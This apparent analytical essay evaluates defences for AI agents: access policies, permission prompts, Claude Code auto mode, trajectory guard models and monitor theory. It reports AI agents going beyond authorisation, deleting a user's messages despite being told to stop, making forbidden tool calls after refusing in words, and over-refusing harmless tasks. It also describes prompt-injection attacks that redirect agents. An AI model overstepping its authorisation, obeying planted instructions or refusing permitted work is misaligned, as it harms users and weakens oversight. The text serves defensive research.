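Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the same set of tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for AgentSandbox. GPT-4o again ran the agent, and it also wrote the policies. They compared several ways of handling policy changes:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Policy written from the user's request and never changed | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
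| A careful person reviews the policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of injection attacks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of those that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

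The 2.5% result is the most relevant to the reduction claim. The model wrote the rules before the agent had read anything an attacker could control, and nothing could loosen them afterwards. Safety still depended on a model's judgement, but the attacker had no chance to influence it. The 1.0% result is better, but it is little evidence for Progent's formal guarantee. Automatic approval let every expansion through, so the result reflects the model's choice of rules. The 0% result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, who never allows unrestricted payments and always spots a malicious address.

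Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which labels agents, tools and databases with security attributes and blocks forbidden flows between them. No attack succeeded in their tests, which included AgentDojo, and SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an agent with no defence. Strict isolation can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that puts each tool in its own compartment, completed up to 34% fewer tasks in the same comparison.

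CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but papers differ slightly on how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a modest loss of usefulness and predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

These results are excellent, but they apply only to attacks that require a forbidden action. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an AI travel agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. They reasoned, sensibly, that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could falsify them and fool a person too. But Progent would have allowed the bookings, because the user had asked the agent to book a hotel. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't defend against attacks that use only the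 privileges a task requires.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that hides tools such as "send" and "delete" from an agent until trusted evidence, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient, shows that the agent may use them. In tests with seven models, the system stopped planted text from triggering calls to the hidden tools, and the agents still finished tasks that properly needed those tools. The defence collapsed when Iyer and Babu let the planted text forge the confirmation. The system also doesn't stop an agent from using a revealed tool with the wrong arguments.

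### Who writes the policy?

The main difficulty with least privilege is that someone has to know what access a task needs. People are bad at this even for conventional software. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% had more access than they needed. Professionals set up many of those systems, whereas someone who tells an agent to sort out their inbox doesn't write an access policy.

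Google security engineers Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, argue against relying on fixed rules alone, but they do want rules enforced by a "policy engine" outside the model. For example, it might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. This kind of rule works well because most of what matters can be judged from the price. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a similar check that blocks a $10,000 refund when a request tells the agent to ignore its safety instructions.

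An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be sending a summary the user wanted or leaking the document to an attacker. The tools and their order are the same in both cases, so a simple rule about them must either permit the leak or block the summary. Díaz and colleagues conclude that fixed rules lack the context versatile agents need, and that models' own judgement is too easy to manipulate. They recommend combining the two, which amounts to rejecting the strong version.

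Defenders of access control can reply that each task can have its own policy. If the user asks for a summary to go to Priya, the policy for that task can allow email only to Priya, which lets the summary through and blocks a leak to anyone else. Díaz and colleagues themselves want a general-purpose agent's permissions to match each request, so that an agent helping with a short story can't delete files. Progent's results show that task-specific policies often work.

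It also means that every request needs a new policy, which in practice a language model will usually write. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is circular, because if the model that receives the permissions also writes them, an attacker who manipulates the model can use the authorisation process itself to gain access. The paper considers several solutions. The system could show the user a proposed policy in plain words, but reading it takes effort. It could use pre-approved policies for common tasks, but these won't fit unusual ones. Or researchers could develop a mathematically precise way to turn ordinary language into permissions, but nobody has yet done this with guarantees.

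Progent avoids part of the problem by writing its initial policy from the user's request alone. Later updates also use tool results, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in those results could lead the system to relax its rules. The solver makes any loosening visible, but someone still has to reject it.

Other researchers generate the rules before deployment, when there is time to check them. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools. It then revises them using records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict, and records of successful attacks to find missing ones. A solver looks for gaps and contradictions, and an administrator reviews the result. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), Mondl, Maisel and colleagues translate an agent's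 instructions and an organisation's written policies into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. On a set of medical tasks, their generated rules covered substantially more of the written policy than rules earlier researchers had coded by hand.

Automation can greatly reduce the labour, and in this case it produced more complete rules than people did. But a solver can only compare rules with other rules or with a formal requirement, so it can't check whether they express what the hospital meant or whether the hospital forgot something.

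### Permissions that stretch and shrink

As the GitLab example showed, a policy that fits one task may be wrong for the next. Broad access exposes the user to attacks, while narrow access means constant requests for more.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more, up to a limit that its owner sets. Borrowed access expires automatically and uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose one that uses less or return access it has finished with. Agents don't reliably limit their access unprompted. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

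Prices depend partly on what the access allows. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a resource. They multiply the weight by 1/(1 − φ), where φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If the forbidden combination is the three properties in Meta's rule, a session with one of them has φ = 1/3, and the price is 1.5 times the basic price. With two, φ = 2/3 and the price is three times the basic price. The system refuses any access that would add the third. A property still counts after the access expires, because the agent may still have the private data in its context.

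Nobody has yet tested whether this works in practice. A budget would limit how much extra access an agent can hold and for how long, even if the model ignored the prices, but it wouldn't ensure that the agent used the access well. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community had already proposed charging people risk tokens for access to secret documents.

### Errors that the policy inherits

Per-task policies are weakest when the user's request is unclear. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user says "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him sensitive information. There is no attacker, and the user did ask for the email.

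A rule that names the right Mike would prevent this, but if a model writes the rule from the same sentence, it can make the same mistake. The rule will then permit the wrong email and block the right one. Asking the user "Which Mike?" would solve the problem, as long as the software detects the ambiguity and the user reads the question before answering.

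## Do permission prompts keep a person in charge?

Like any permission prompt, asking the user which Mike they meant helps only if the user reads the question. A prompt works as a control only if the person who sees it understands the proposed action, can foresee its effect, and sometimes says no, because a person who approves everything provides no more protection than having nobody there.

The harness also has to block the action until the person answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but no software enforced the instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

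### What the person can see

Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people read or understood the permissions a phone listed when they installed an app. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, review the phone research and point out that agents add a difficulty. Phone permissions concern access to particular resources, whereas a coding agent asks about commands it has chosen while working, so the developer has to work out both what each command does and whether it is part of the task.

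A permission prompt sometimes leaves out information the person needs to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy raw invoice data into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and none of them shows that the file contains raw data.

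To measure how much the wording of a prompt matters, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
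| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better prompts clearly help, although the difference between the last two rows could be chance. But people using the best design still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as people using the plainest one. They also judged only twelve requests, far fewer than a long coding session can produce.

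### How people answer in practice

Anthropic has published the most data on this, from Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too. How people respond to dangerous commands matters more than the overall approval rate.

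To test whether permission prompts keep a person in charge, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Security people call this approval fatigue, meaning that people who face many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

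Developers guarding their own databases may be more careful than this evidence suggests, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic was arguing for a replacement for prompts. But Lee's blanket approvals for commands he didn't understand were not unusual. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default.

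Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Others write standing rules to skip some prompts, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written one that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python command, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

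Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and monitoring may be a better use of their attention. But it works only if they are watching and have time to react before the harm is done.

A permission prompt lets someone reject a particular command, but they often want to rule out the result, which the agent may still reach another way. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

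### Replacing the person with a model

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because the agent can run commands freely inside it and needs approval only to reach something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

In March 2026, Anthropic released a more radical replacement called auto mode, in which a second model decides whether each risky action falls within what the user asked for. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans that August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan.

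Most actions don't reach the second model. Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do edits to files in the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the second model, which reviews them in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

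The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. But this means that if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

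Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as disabling logs or sending internal data outside, with some exceptions. They also tell it how to interpret consent. For example, a request to clean up branches (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to take over.

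### How often is it wrong?

The full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the action as dangerous but classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

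In the later test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point over auto mode alone, and about 10% would still have got through.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result is excellent, but we can learn little from it about the reviewing model, because Anthropic also reports that only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models with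 no permission checks. Willison still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

An independent test of the spring version found much higher error rates on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks such as cancelling the user's old job for a certain ticket when other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81% of all the unsafe actions. Among the actions it checked, it let through 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together. Anthropic has since improved the reviewing model.

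The test also exposed a gap in the design of auto mode, which doesn't check edits to files in the project folder. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the list of jobs, which was in that folder. Such edits made up 37% of all the actions that changed anything.

### What kind of control is this?

Auto mode resembles access control in how it enforces decisions. If the reviewing model blocks a command, the harness doesn't run it, whatever the agent outputs next. But an ordinary access rule depends on the actor, the operation and the resource, and auto mode can allow or block a command when all three are the same. For example, it should let the agent delete a branch the user specifically asked it to delete, but block the same deletion if the user only said "clean up old branches" and the agent picked that branch itself.

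What auto mode allows can depend heavily on what the user says. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much access various agent defences leave open, found that auto mode refused some tool calls when the instruction to make them came from the agent's background instructions, but allowed every call when the same instruction came from the user. Anthropic says auto mode should refuse a certain category of actions, including sending secrets outside, even when the user asks for them.

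The mechanism looks more like content moderation, since a language model reads text and labels it. But a command that overwrites a project's history contains no offensive text. Whether the command is acceptable depends on whose work it destroys and whether the user wanted that.

Auto mode most resembles the person it replaced, who was also there to judge whether the user would want a given action. This counts against the strong version of the sufficiency claim, because the reduction claim was supposed to make safety independent of a model's judgement. It is weaker evidence that anyone needs a new concept, since courts have long had to decide whether an employee who signed a contract had the authority to sign it.

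### Asking only when it can't be undone

People who want to keep prompts can reasonably reply that agents should ask only about the few irreversible actions, and that people should review finished work instead of each step. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls by its business customers' agents are irreversible. At that rate, a job with 300 tool calls would need two or three prompts. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each prompt should state whether the action can be undone and how.

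The best test of this idea so far is discouraging. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these out-of-scope actions. Others first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the agent ask first, saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, and approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about.

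This experiment doesn't refute the idea of prompting people very rarely, because nobody lost real money and 11 prompts in one short session is still frequent. But it suggests that reducing the number of prompts won't by itself make people careful.

Reviewing finished work suits code best. A reviewer can run the tests and use version control, which records each saved change, to compare the new code with the old and restore the earlier version if something is wrong. Anthropic says checking work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

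Even for code, the name of a command doesn't reveal whether its effects are reversible. A command that resets a project to its last saved version is harmless unless there is unsaved work, in which case it can destroy a day's worth. Auto mode now checks for unsaved work before allowing such commands. If an agent edits a list of jobs, someone can restore the file, but that won't bring back the hours of computing lost if another program has already read the list and stopped a job. Uploading a password changes nothing on the user's machine, but nobody can undo the disclosure once the recipient has seen it.

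Sent messages and payments are even harder to undo. A company can't unsend an email once someone has read it, and recovering a payment may depend on the recipient's cooperation. If an agent that answers customers has to ask before every irreversible action, it has to ask before every reply. Someone who has to approve two hundred replies a day will soon be approving them without reading them carefully. The company could instead hold outgoing messages for an hour so that they can be cancelled, but this only helps if someone checks them in that time.

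## Can content classifiers judge actions as well as text?

Content classifiers can pick out the few replies that need attention, so nobody has to read two hundred a day. Companies that run chatbots already use them because they are cheap and unaffected by fatigue. The reduction claim relies on classifiers only for harm that an agent does through text, but they would be far more useful if they could also recognise harmful actions.

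### How a moderation classifier works

Developers of a content classifier start with a list of forbidden categories, such as threats or instructions for making weapons, and guidelines on where the line falls in each. *Llama Guard* (2023), which describes an early classifier based on a language model, treats both as prerequisites. The developers then collect example messages, label each one, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model gives each new message a score, roughly its confidence that the message is forbidden. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more forbidden text but also blocks more harmless text.

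These classifiers, also called guard models, were built to judge text, and they do it fairly well. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's four best models scored 85% or 86% on GuardBench, a collection of 40 moderation datasets.

An operator can use a guard model to check a user's request to an agent, each tool call before the harness runs it, or the result the tool returns. All three are text, so this is technically easy. But a tool call is often just a short command, and the harm it does depends mostly on things outside the command.

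Suppose an agent issues a command that deletes every record in a "customers" table. In one case, a developer has asked it to reset the test database on her laptop, which contains invented customers and takes a minute to rebuild. In another, she has asked it to find out why a report is slow, and it is working on the company's live database. The command is identical in both cases, so a classifier that sees only the command must either block the routine reset or allow the loss of the company's records, however much training it has had. To do better, it needs to know what the developer asked for and which database the agent is using. The only evidence of which database it is may be a settings file that the agent read forty steps earlier.

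### Guard models on agent trajectories

Text guards work much better on agents when the user's request is harmful. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on about 7,200 tool calls, each with the steps that led up to it. When the calls came from harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of the unsafe ones and Qwen3Guard caught 85%. On two sets that included prompt injections, Llama Guard 3 caught 15% and 22%, and Qwen3Guard caught 8% and 2%. A harmful request contains words that match a forbidden category, but in an injection attack the user's request is innocent and the tool call may just send a file to an address.

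Two other tests use whole trajectories. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports results on ATBench, which has 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories averaging nine turns. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, studied agents that go wrong with no attacker involved, for example by sending private notes to the wrong contact while rescheduling a meeting. Their main test has 400 unsafe and 136 safe trajectories. The two papers' published scores imply these rates:

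| Guard model | ATBench: unsafe caught | ATBench: safe flagged | HINTBench: unsafe caught | HINTBench: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, for text | 7% | 0% | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard, for text | 11% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, for text | 3% | 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| AgentDoG 7B, for agents | 96% | 21% | 96% | 93% |

The text guards raised few false alarms because they rarely flagged anything. PolyGuard, another text guard, flagged 88% of the unsafe trajectories on ATBench, but also 40% of the safe ones.

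General-purpose models did better than most of the specialised guards. On ATBench, GPT-5.2 caught 98% of the unsafe trajectories and wrongly flagged 18% of the safe ones, although it had helped to label the test, which probably inflated its scores. On HINTBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 88% of the unsafe trajectories and wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones. It classified 85% of all the trajectories correctly, compared with 93% for people trained on the labelling guidelines.

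*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a comparison of 13 general models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 tool-calling traces. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at handling structured data, such as the format agents use for tool calls. It barely correlated with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Part of the problem may therefore be that models trained on conversations are bad at reading tool calls.

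Timing is a more serious problem. To prevent harm, a guard has to recognise it before the agent finishes, so Wang and colleagues also cut each unsafe trajectory off just after its first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 40% of these shortened trajectories, less than half its rate on complete ones. Chen and colleagues found that detection improved in the later stages of a trajectory. Both results make sense if evidence builds up as an agent works. By the time the evidence is clear, the agent may already have sent the private notes to the wrong person.

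### Do refusals in chat carry over to actions?

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which could make an outside classifier less important, but early results for agents were poor. In 2024 research, a browser agent running on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, even though the model refused the same requests in chat.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six newer models in 17,420 runs, most of which involved harmful requests such as extracting confidential patient records. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of the harmful runs and GPT-5.2 in 31%. Explicit safety instructions raised these figures to 95% and 73%. Sometimes a model refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused in words.

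The scoring was strict. In most of the test, any call to a tool holding sensitive data counted as forbidden, and 3.8% of legitimate control runs also broke the rules. Claude's lead came mainly from using no tools in 74% of the neutral runs. When it did use tools, it was about as unsafe as the other models.

In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak but still tried to read four secret passwords and keys, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The access rules blocked the attempt. Across the experiment, enforcing such rules reduced leaks of personal data for all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. This is good evidence for putting access control first. It also shows that the combination can fail when the model relies on the access rules to block a call that the person who wrote them expected the model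 to refuse.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared chat and agent versions of the same requests on five open-weight models. When given tools, the models made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they refused in chat, depending on the model. An internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the signal prevented some of these calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

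The software around a model also makes a large difference to whether it attempts harmful tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks in a basic setup, but both refused more than 90% when given a separate safety-reasoning step and the option to refuse as one of their available actions. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) likewise found that agents built on multi-part frameworks attempted about 95% or more of harmful tasks, however well the underlying model had been trained for safety. Claude models running without such a framework attempted substantially fewer.

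*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models on hacking tasks and recorded whether they noticed that they were in a production (live) environment. Few models refused because of the environment. Six refused at most 5% of the tasks, and three of those, including Claude Opus 4.5, never refused.

The latest models do much better on harmful requests, but they also fail to complete some harmless ones. *SEAM* (2026) pairs each harmful task for a computer-use agent with a similar harmless one. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, and GPT-6.1-sol took it in 3.6% of its runs. But Opus 5.5 stopped before finishing in 21% of the harmless tasks, usually citing a risk, and GPT-6.1-sol did so in 7%. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 5, which refuses malicious requests much more reliably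 than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones.

### False alarms over a working day

Suppose a company's agents make 5,000 tool calls a day, ten of them harmful, and the company checks every call with TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained for this purpose. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *StepGuard* that TS-Guard correctly classified 94.4% of safe examples and 74.7% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would catch seven or eight of the ten harmful calls. It would also flag 5.6% of the 4,990 harmless calls, or about 279 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 38 would be real.

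If p is the share of calls that are harmful, d the share of harmful calls that the guard catches, and f the share of harmless calls it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). In test sets, p is often one half, as in ATBench and in OpenAI's *prompt injection detection*, which tests a guard that checks tool calls against the user's goal. On a set like that, 93% of TS-Guard's alarms would be real. If only ten calls in 5,000 were harmful, with the same d and f, under 3% would be.

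*SafePred* (2026) measured false-alarm rates between 2.5% and 6.2% for four other guards, so TS-Guard's rate is fairly typical. Anthropic's figure for auto mode was much lower, at 0.4%. The last column below assumes that false alarms are independent, meaning that one false alarm in a task makes another neither more nor less likely:

| Harmless calls flagged | False alarms per day | Tasks with at least one, out of 100 |
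|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 279 | 94 |
| 2.5% | 125 | 72 |
| 0.4% | 20 | 18 |

The daily totals don't depend on whether false alarms are independent across calls, but the number of interrupted tasks does. If they are independent and each harmless call has a probability f of being flagged, a task of 50 harmless calls has a 1 − (1 − f)^50 chance of at least one false alarm. So a small error rate per call can become a large one per task, especially under the rule in *DreamGuard* (2026), which counts a whole trajectory as flagged if the guard flags any step.

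Real errors probably cluster, because a guard that misreads a command once is likely to misread it every time. Zheng and colleagues found that TS-Guard's verdicts on safe examples flipped only 0.7% of the time, although 5.6% of them were wrong, which suggests that most of its false alarms are repeatable. In the extreme case, all 279 false alarms could fall within six tasks. The company could then find the few commands responsible and write exceptions for them.

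Clustered errors are much worse when they are missed harms. If misses were independent, TS-Guard would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all ten harmful calls. If all ten came from one attack, and the guard caught either all of them or none, the chance would be about one in four. An attacker who can keep trying will also look for the kind of attack the guard doesn't detect.

Asking a person to review nearly 300 alarms a day would bring back approval fatigue, and stopping the agent at each one would ruin most of its work if the false alarms were spread across its tasks. Mou and colleagues instead return the guard's reasons to the agent so that it can try something safer. In their tests, this reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and improved the completion of legitimate tasks under prompt injection by about 10%. With this feedback, the agent can usually still finish its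 task after a false alarm.

### Retraining on trajectories

Defenders of classifiers can reasonably reply that the text guards failed because nobody had trained them to judge agents. On the two sets that included prompt injections, TS-Guard caught 94% and 89% of unsafe calls, while the text guards caught between 2% and 22%. TS-Guard also caught 97% of the unsafe calls that came from harmful requests.

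Zheng and colleagues' own guard, StepGuard, shows that better training data can help. They generated a trajectory with one clearly unsafe step, kept everything before that step, and wrote two safe continuations. In one, the agent declines the risky action, and in the other, it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. They also added harmless trajectories that used the same tools, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a particular tool as a sign of danger.

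The resulting model is small but about as accurate as GPT-5.4. As a live guard on AgentDojo and another injection test, it reduced successful attacks by 77% on average and lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by only 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which tests agents with harmful requests, it reduced the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell from 71% to 53%.

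Good results on one test don't always carry over to another. AgentDoG's 7B version flagged 21% of safe trajectories on ATBench and 93% on HINTBench. ATBench's trajectories come from the same generation method as AgentDoG's training data. Zheng and colleagues found that a smaller version wrongly flagged about three-quarters of safe examples. AgentDoG performed about equally well on safe and unsafe cases in 60 trajectories that Wang and colleagues reconstructed from real office agents, but that is a small sample.

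StepGuard generalised better. It was trained on only two sources of risk, malicious requests and prompt injection, but it classified 75% of trajectories correctly when the risk came from six other sources. The model it was built from classified 50% correctly. Retraining works, but a company can't assume that a published false-alarm rate will hold for its own agents.

### Is this still content moderation?

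The labels for these newer guards cover different things from the labels for chat. The first question in Wang and colleagues' labelling guidelines is "Did the user authorize this action?" If a user asks an agent to compare hotels and it books one, the booking is a violation, even if the hotel is excellent and the agent's message to it is polite. AgentDoG's categories cover where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. They include both offensive text and spending money without confirmation.

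One of AgentDoG's examples resembles the email to the wrong Mike. An agent sends 200 yuan to one of three contacts named Zhang Wei without asking which one the user meant, and the payment contains no objectionable text.

One could still call this content moderation, since the model also learns from labelled examples and chat moderators have always had to consider context. Chat moderators use context to work out what a message means, such as whether a sentence is a threat or a joke between friends. A guard that checks authorisation may still need to establish whether the user wanted an action, even when it is clear what the action does. *TRACE* (2026) similarly separates the harmfulness of text from whether a tool call obeys explicit rules, and both from risk that emerges over a long trajectory.

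The claim that agent safety reduces to content moderation and access control is much easier to defend if content moderation includes any model that reads a record of actions and decides whether they were acceptable. But this is only because content moderation would then include a general supervisor of behaviour.

Deciding what a user authorised is hard even for people. Three annotators checked each of 1,147 candidate trajectories for HINTBench, and they all agreed on whether to accept it in 71% of cases. Wang and colleagues kept only trajectories that all three accepted, so the test probably leaves out many of the ambiguous cases that a guard would meet in practice. The four models that labelled ATBench disagreed about whether a trajectory was safe in 227 of 500 cases, which then went to human experts. Training on more examples can make a guard better at predicting what such experts would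 decide, but it doesn't supply missing information about the user's intent, such as which Zhang Wei the user meant.

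## Can permissions stop a harmful sequence of allowed steps?

Access rules and many guard models usually check one tool call at a time, but some harm appears only when several harmless calls combine. In a comment to NIST, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an agent that has no access to a company's HR system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

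Suppose a project manager asks such an agent what each of the six people on a team costs per day. The agent opens the team's budget, which lists total pay of $720,000 a year. It then finds offer letters for five of the six, with salaries of $135,000, $128,000, $118,000, $110,000 and $104,000. These add up to $595,000, so if the letters are up to date, the sixth person, Dana, earns $125,000.

The agent had permission to open all six documents, and none of them contains Dana's salary. The model calculated it by subtraction, without making a tool call that an access rule could check. A content classifier would not flag a budget or an offer letter.

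The agent could work out Dana's salary even if the permissions mistake were fixed and the offer letters were no longer in shared storage. If the team's total pay was $720,000 in March and $595,000 in April, and the only change was that Dana left, her salary is the difference, $125,000. Both totals are ordinary budget figures, and nobody's pay can be worked out from either one alone.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this problem aggregation inference. An agent combines several items it is authorised to access and produces a new result. Permissions determine whether the agent may read each item, but not whether the person asking may know the result. People who run statistical databases or handle classified records have long had to deal with this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the database research assumed a fixed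 set of data and statistical queries, whereas an agent combines whatever its tools return.

Dana's case counts against the reduction claim only if no one could have written a rule beforehand that stops the inference and still lets the agent do its job.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce by watching each step a program takes and stopping the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way.

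Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a rule only if two conditions hold. Whether a run of the program breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, and every run that breaks it must do so at a definite step, in a way that no later steps can undo. Rules that meet both conditions are called safety properties, a technical term that doesn't imply the rule makes anyone safe.

A monitor can enforce ordinary access control, because the violation occurs when the program attempts a forbidden operation. It can also enforce many rules about sequences of operations. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block it from sending anything. Basin and colleagues (2012) also classify history-dependent access rules as enforceable.

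So the theorem doesn't show that permissions are useless against harmful sequences. A monitor could easily enforce a ban on opening the budget and all five offer letters by keeping a list of what the agent had opened and refusing access to whichever of the six documents was left.

The company's actual goal is to keep the agent's answers from revealing Dana's salary, and no monitor can enforce exactly that. Suppose the agent writes that everyone on the team earns at least $100,000. That sentence reveals something about Dana's pay if the agent would have written something else had she earned $95,000, but nothing if it would have written the same sentence whatever she earned. A monitor can check only what the agent wrote, not what it would have written if Dana's salary had been different.

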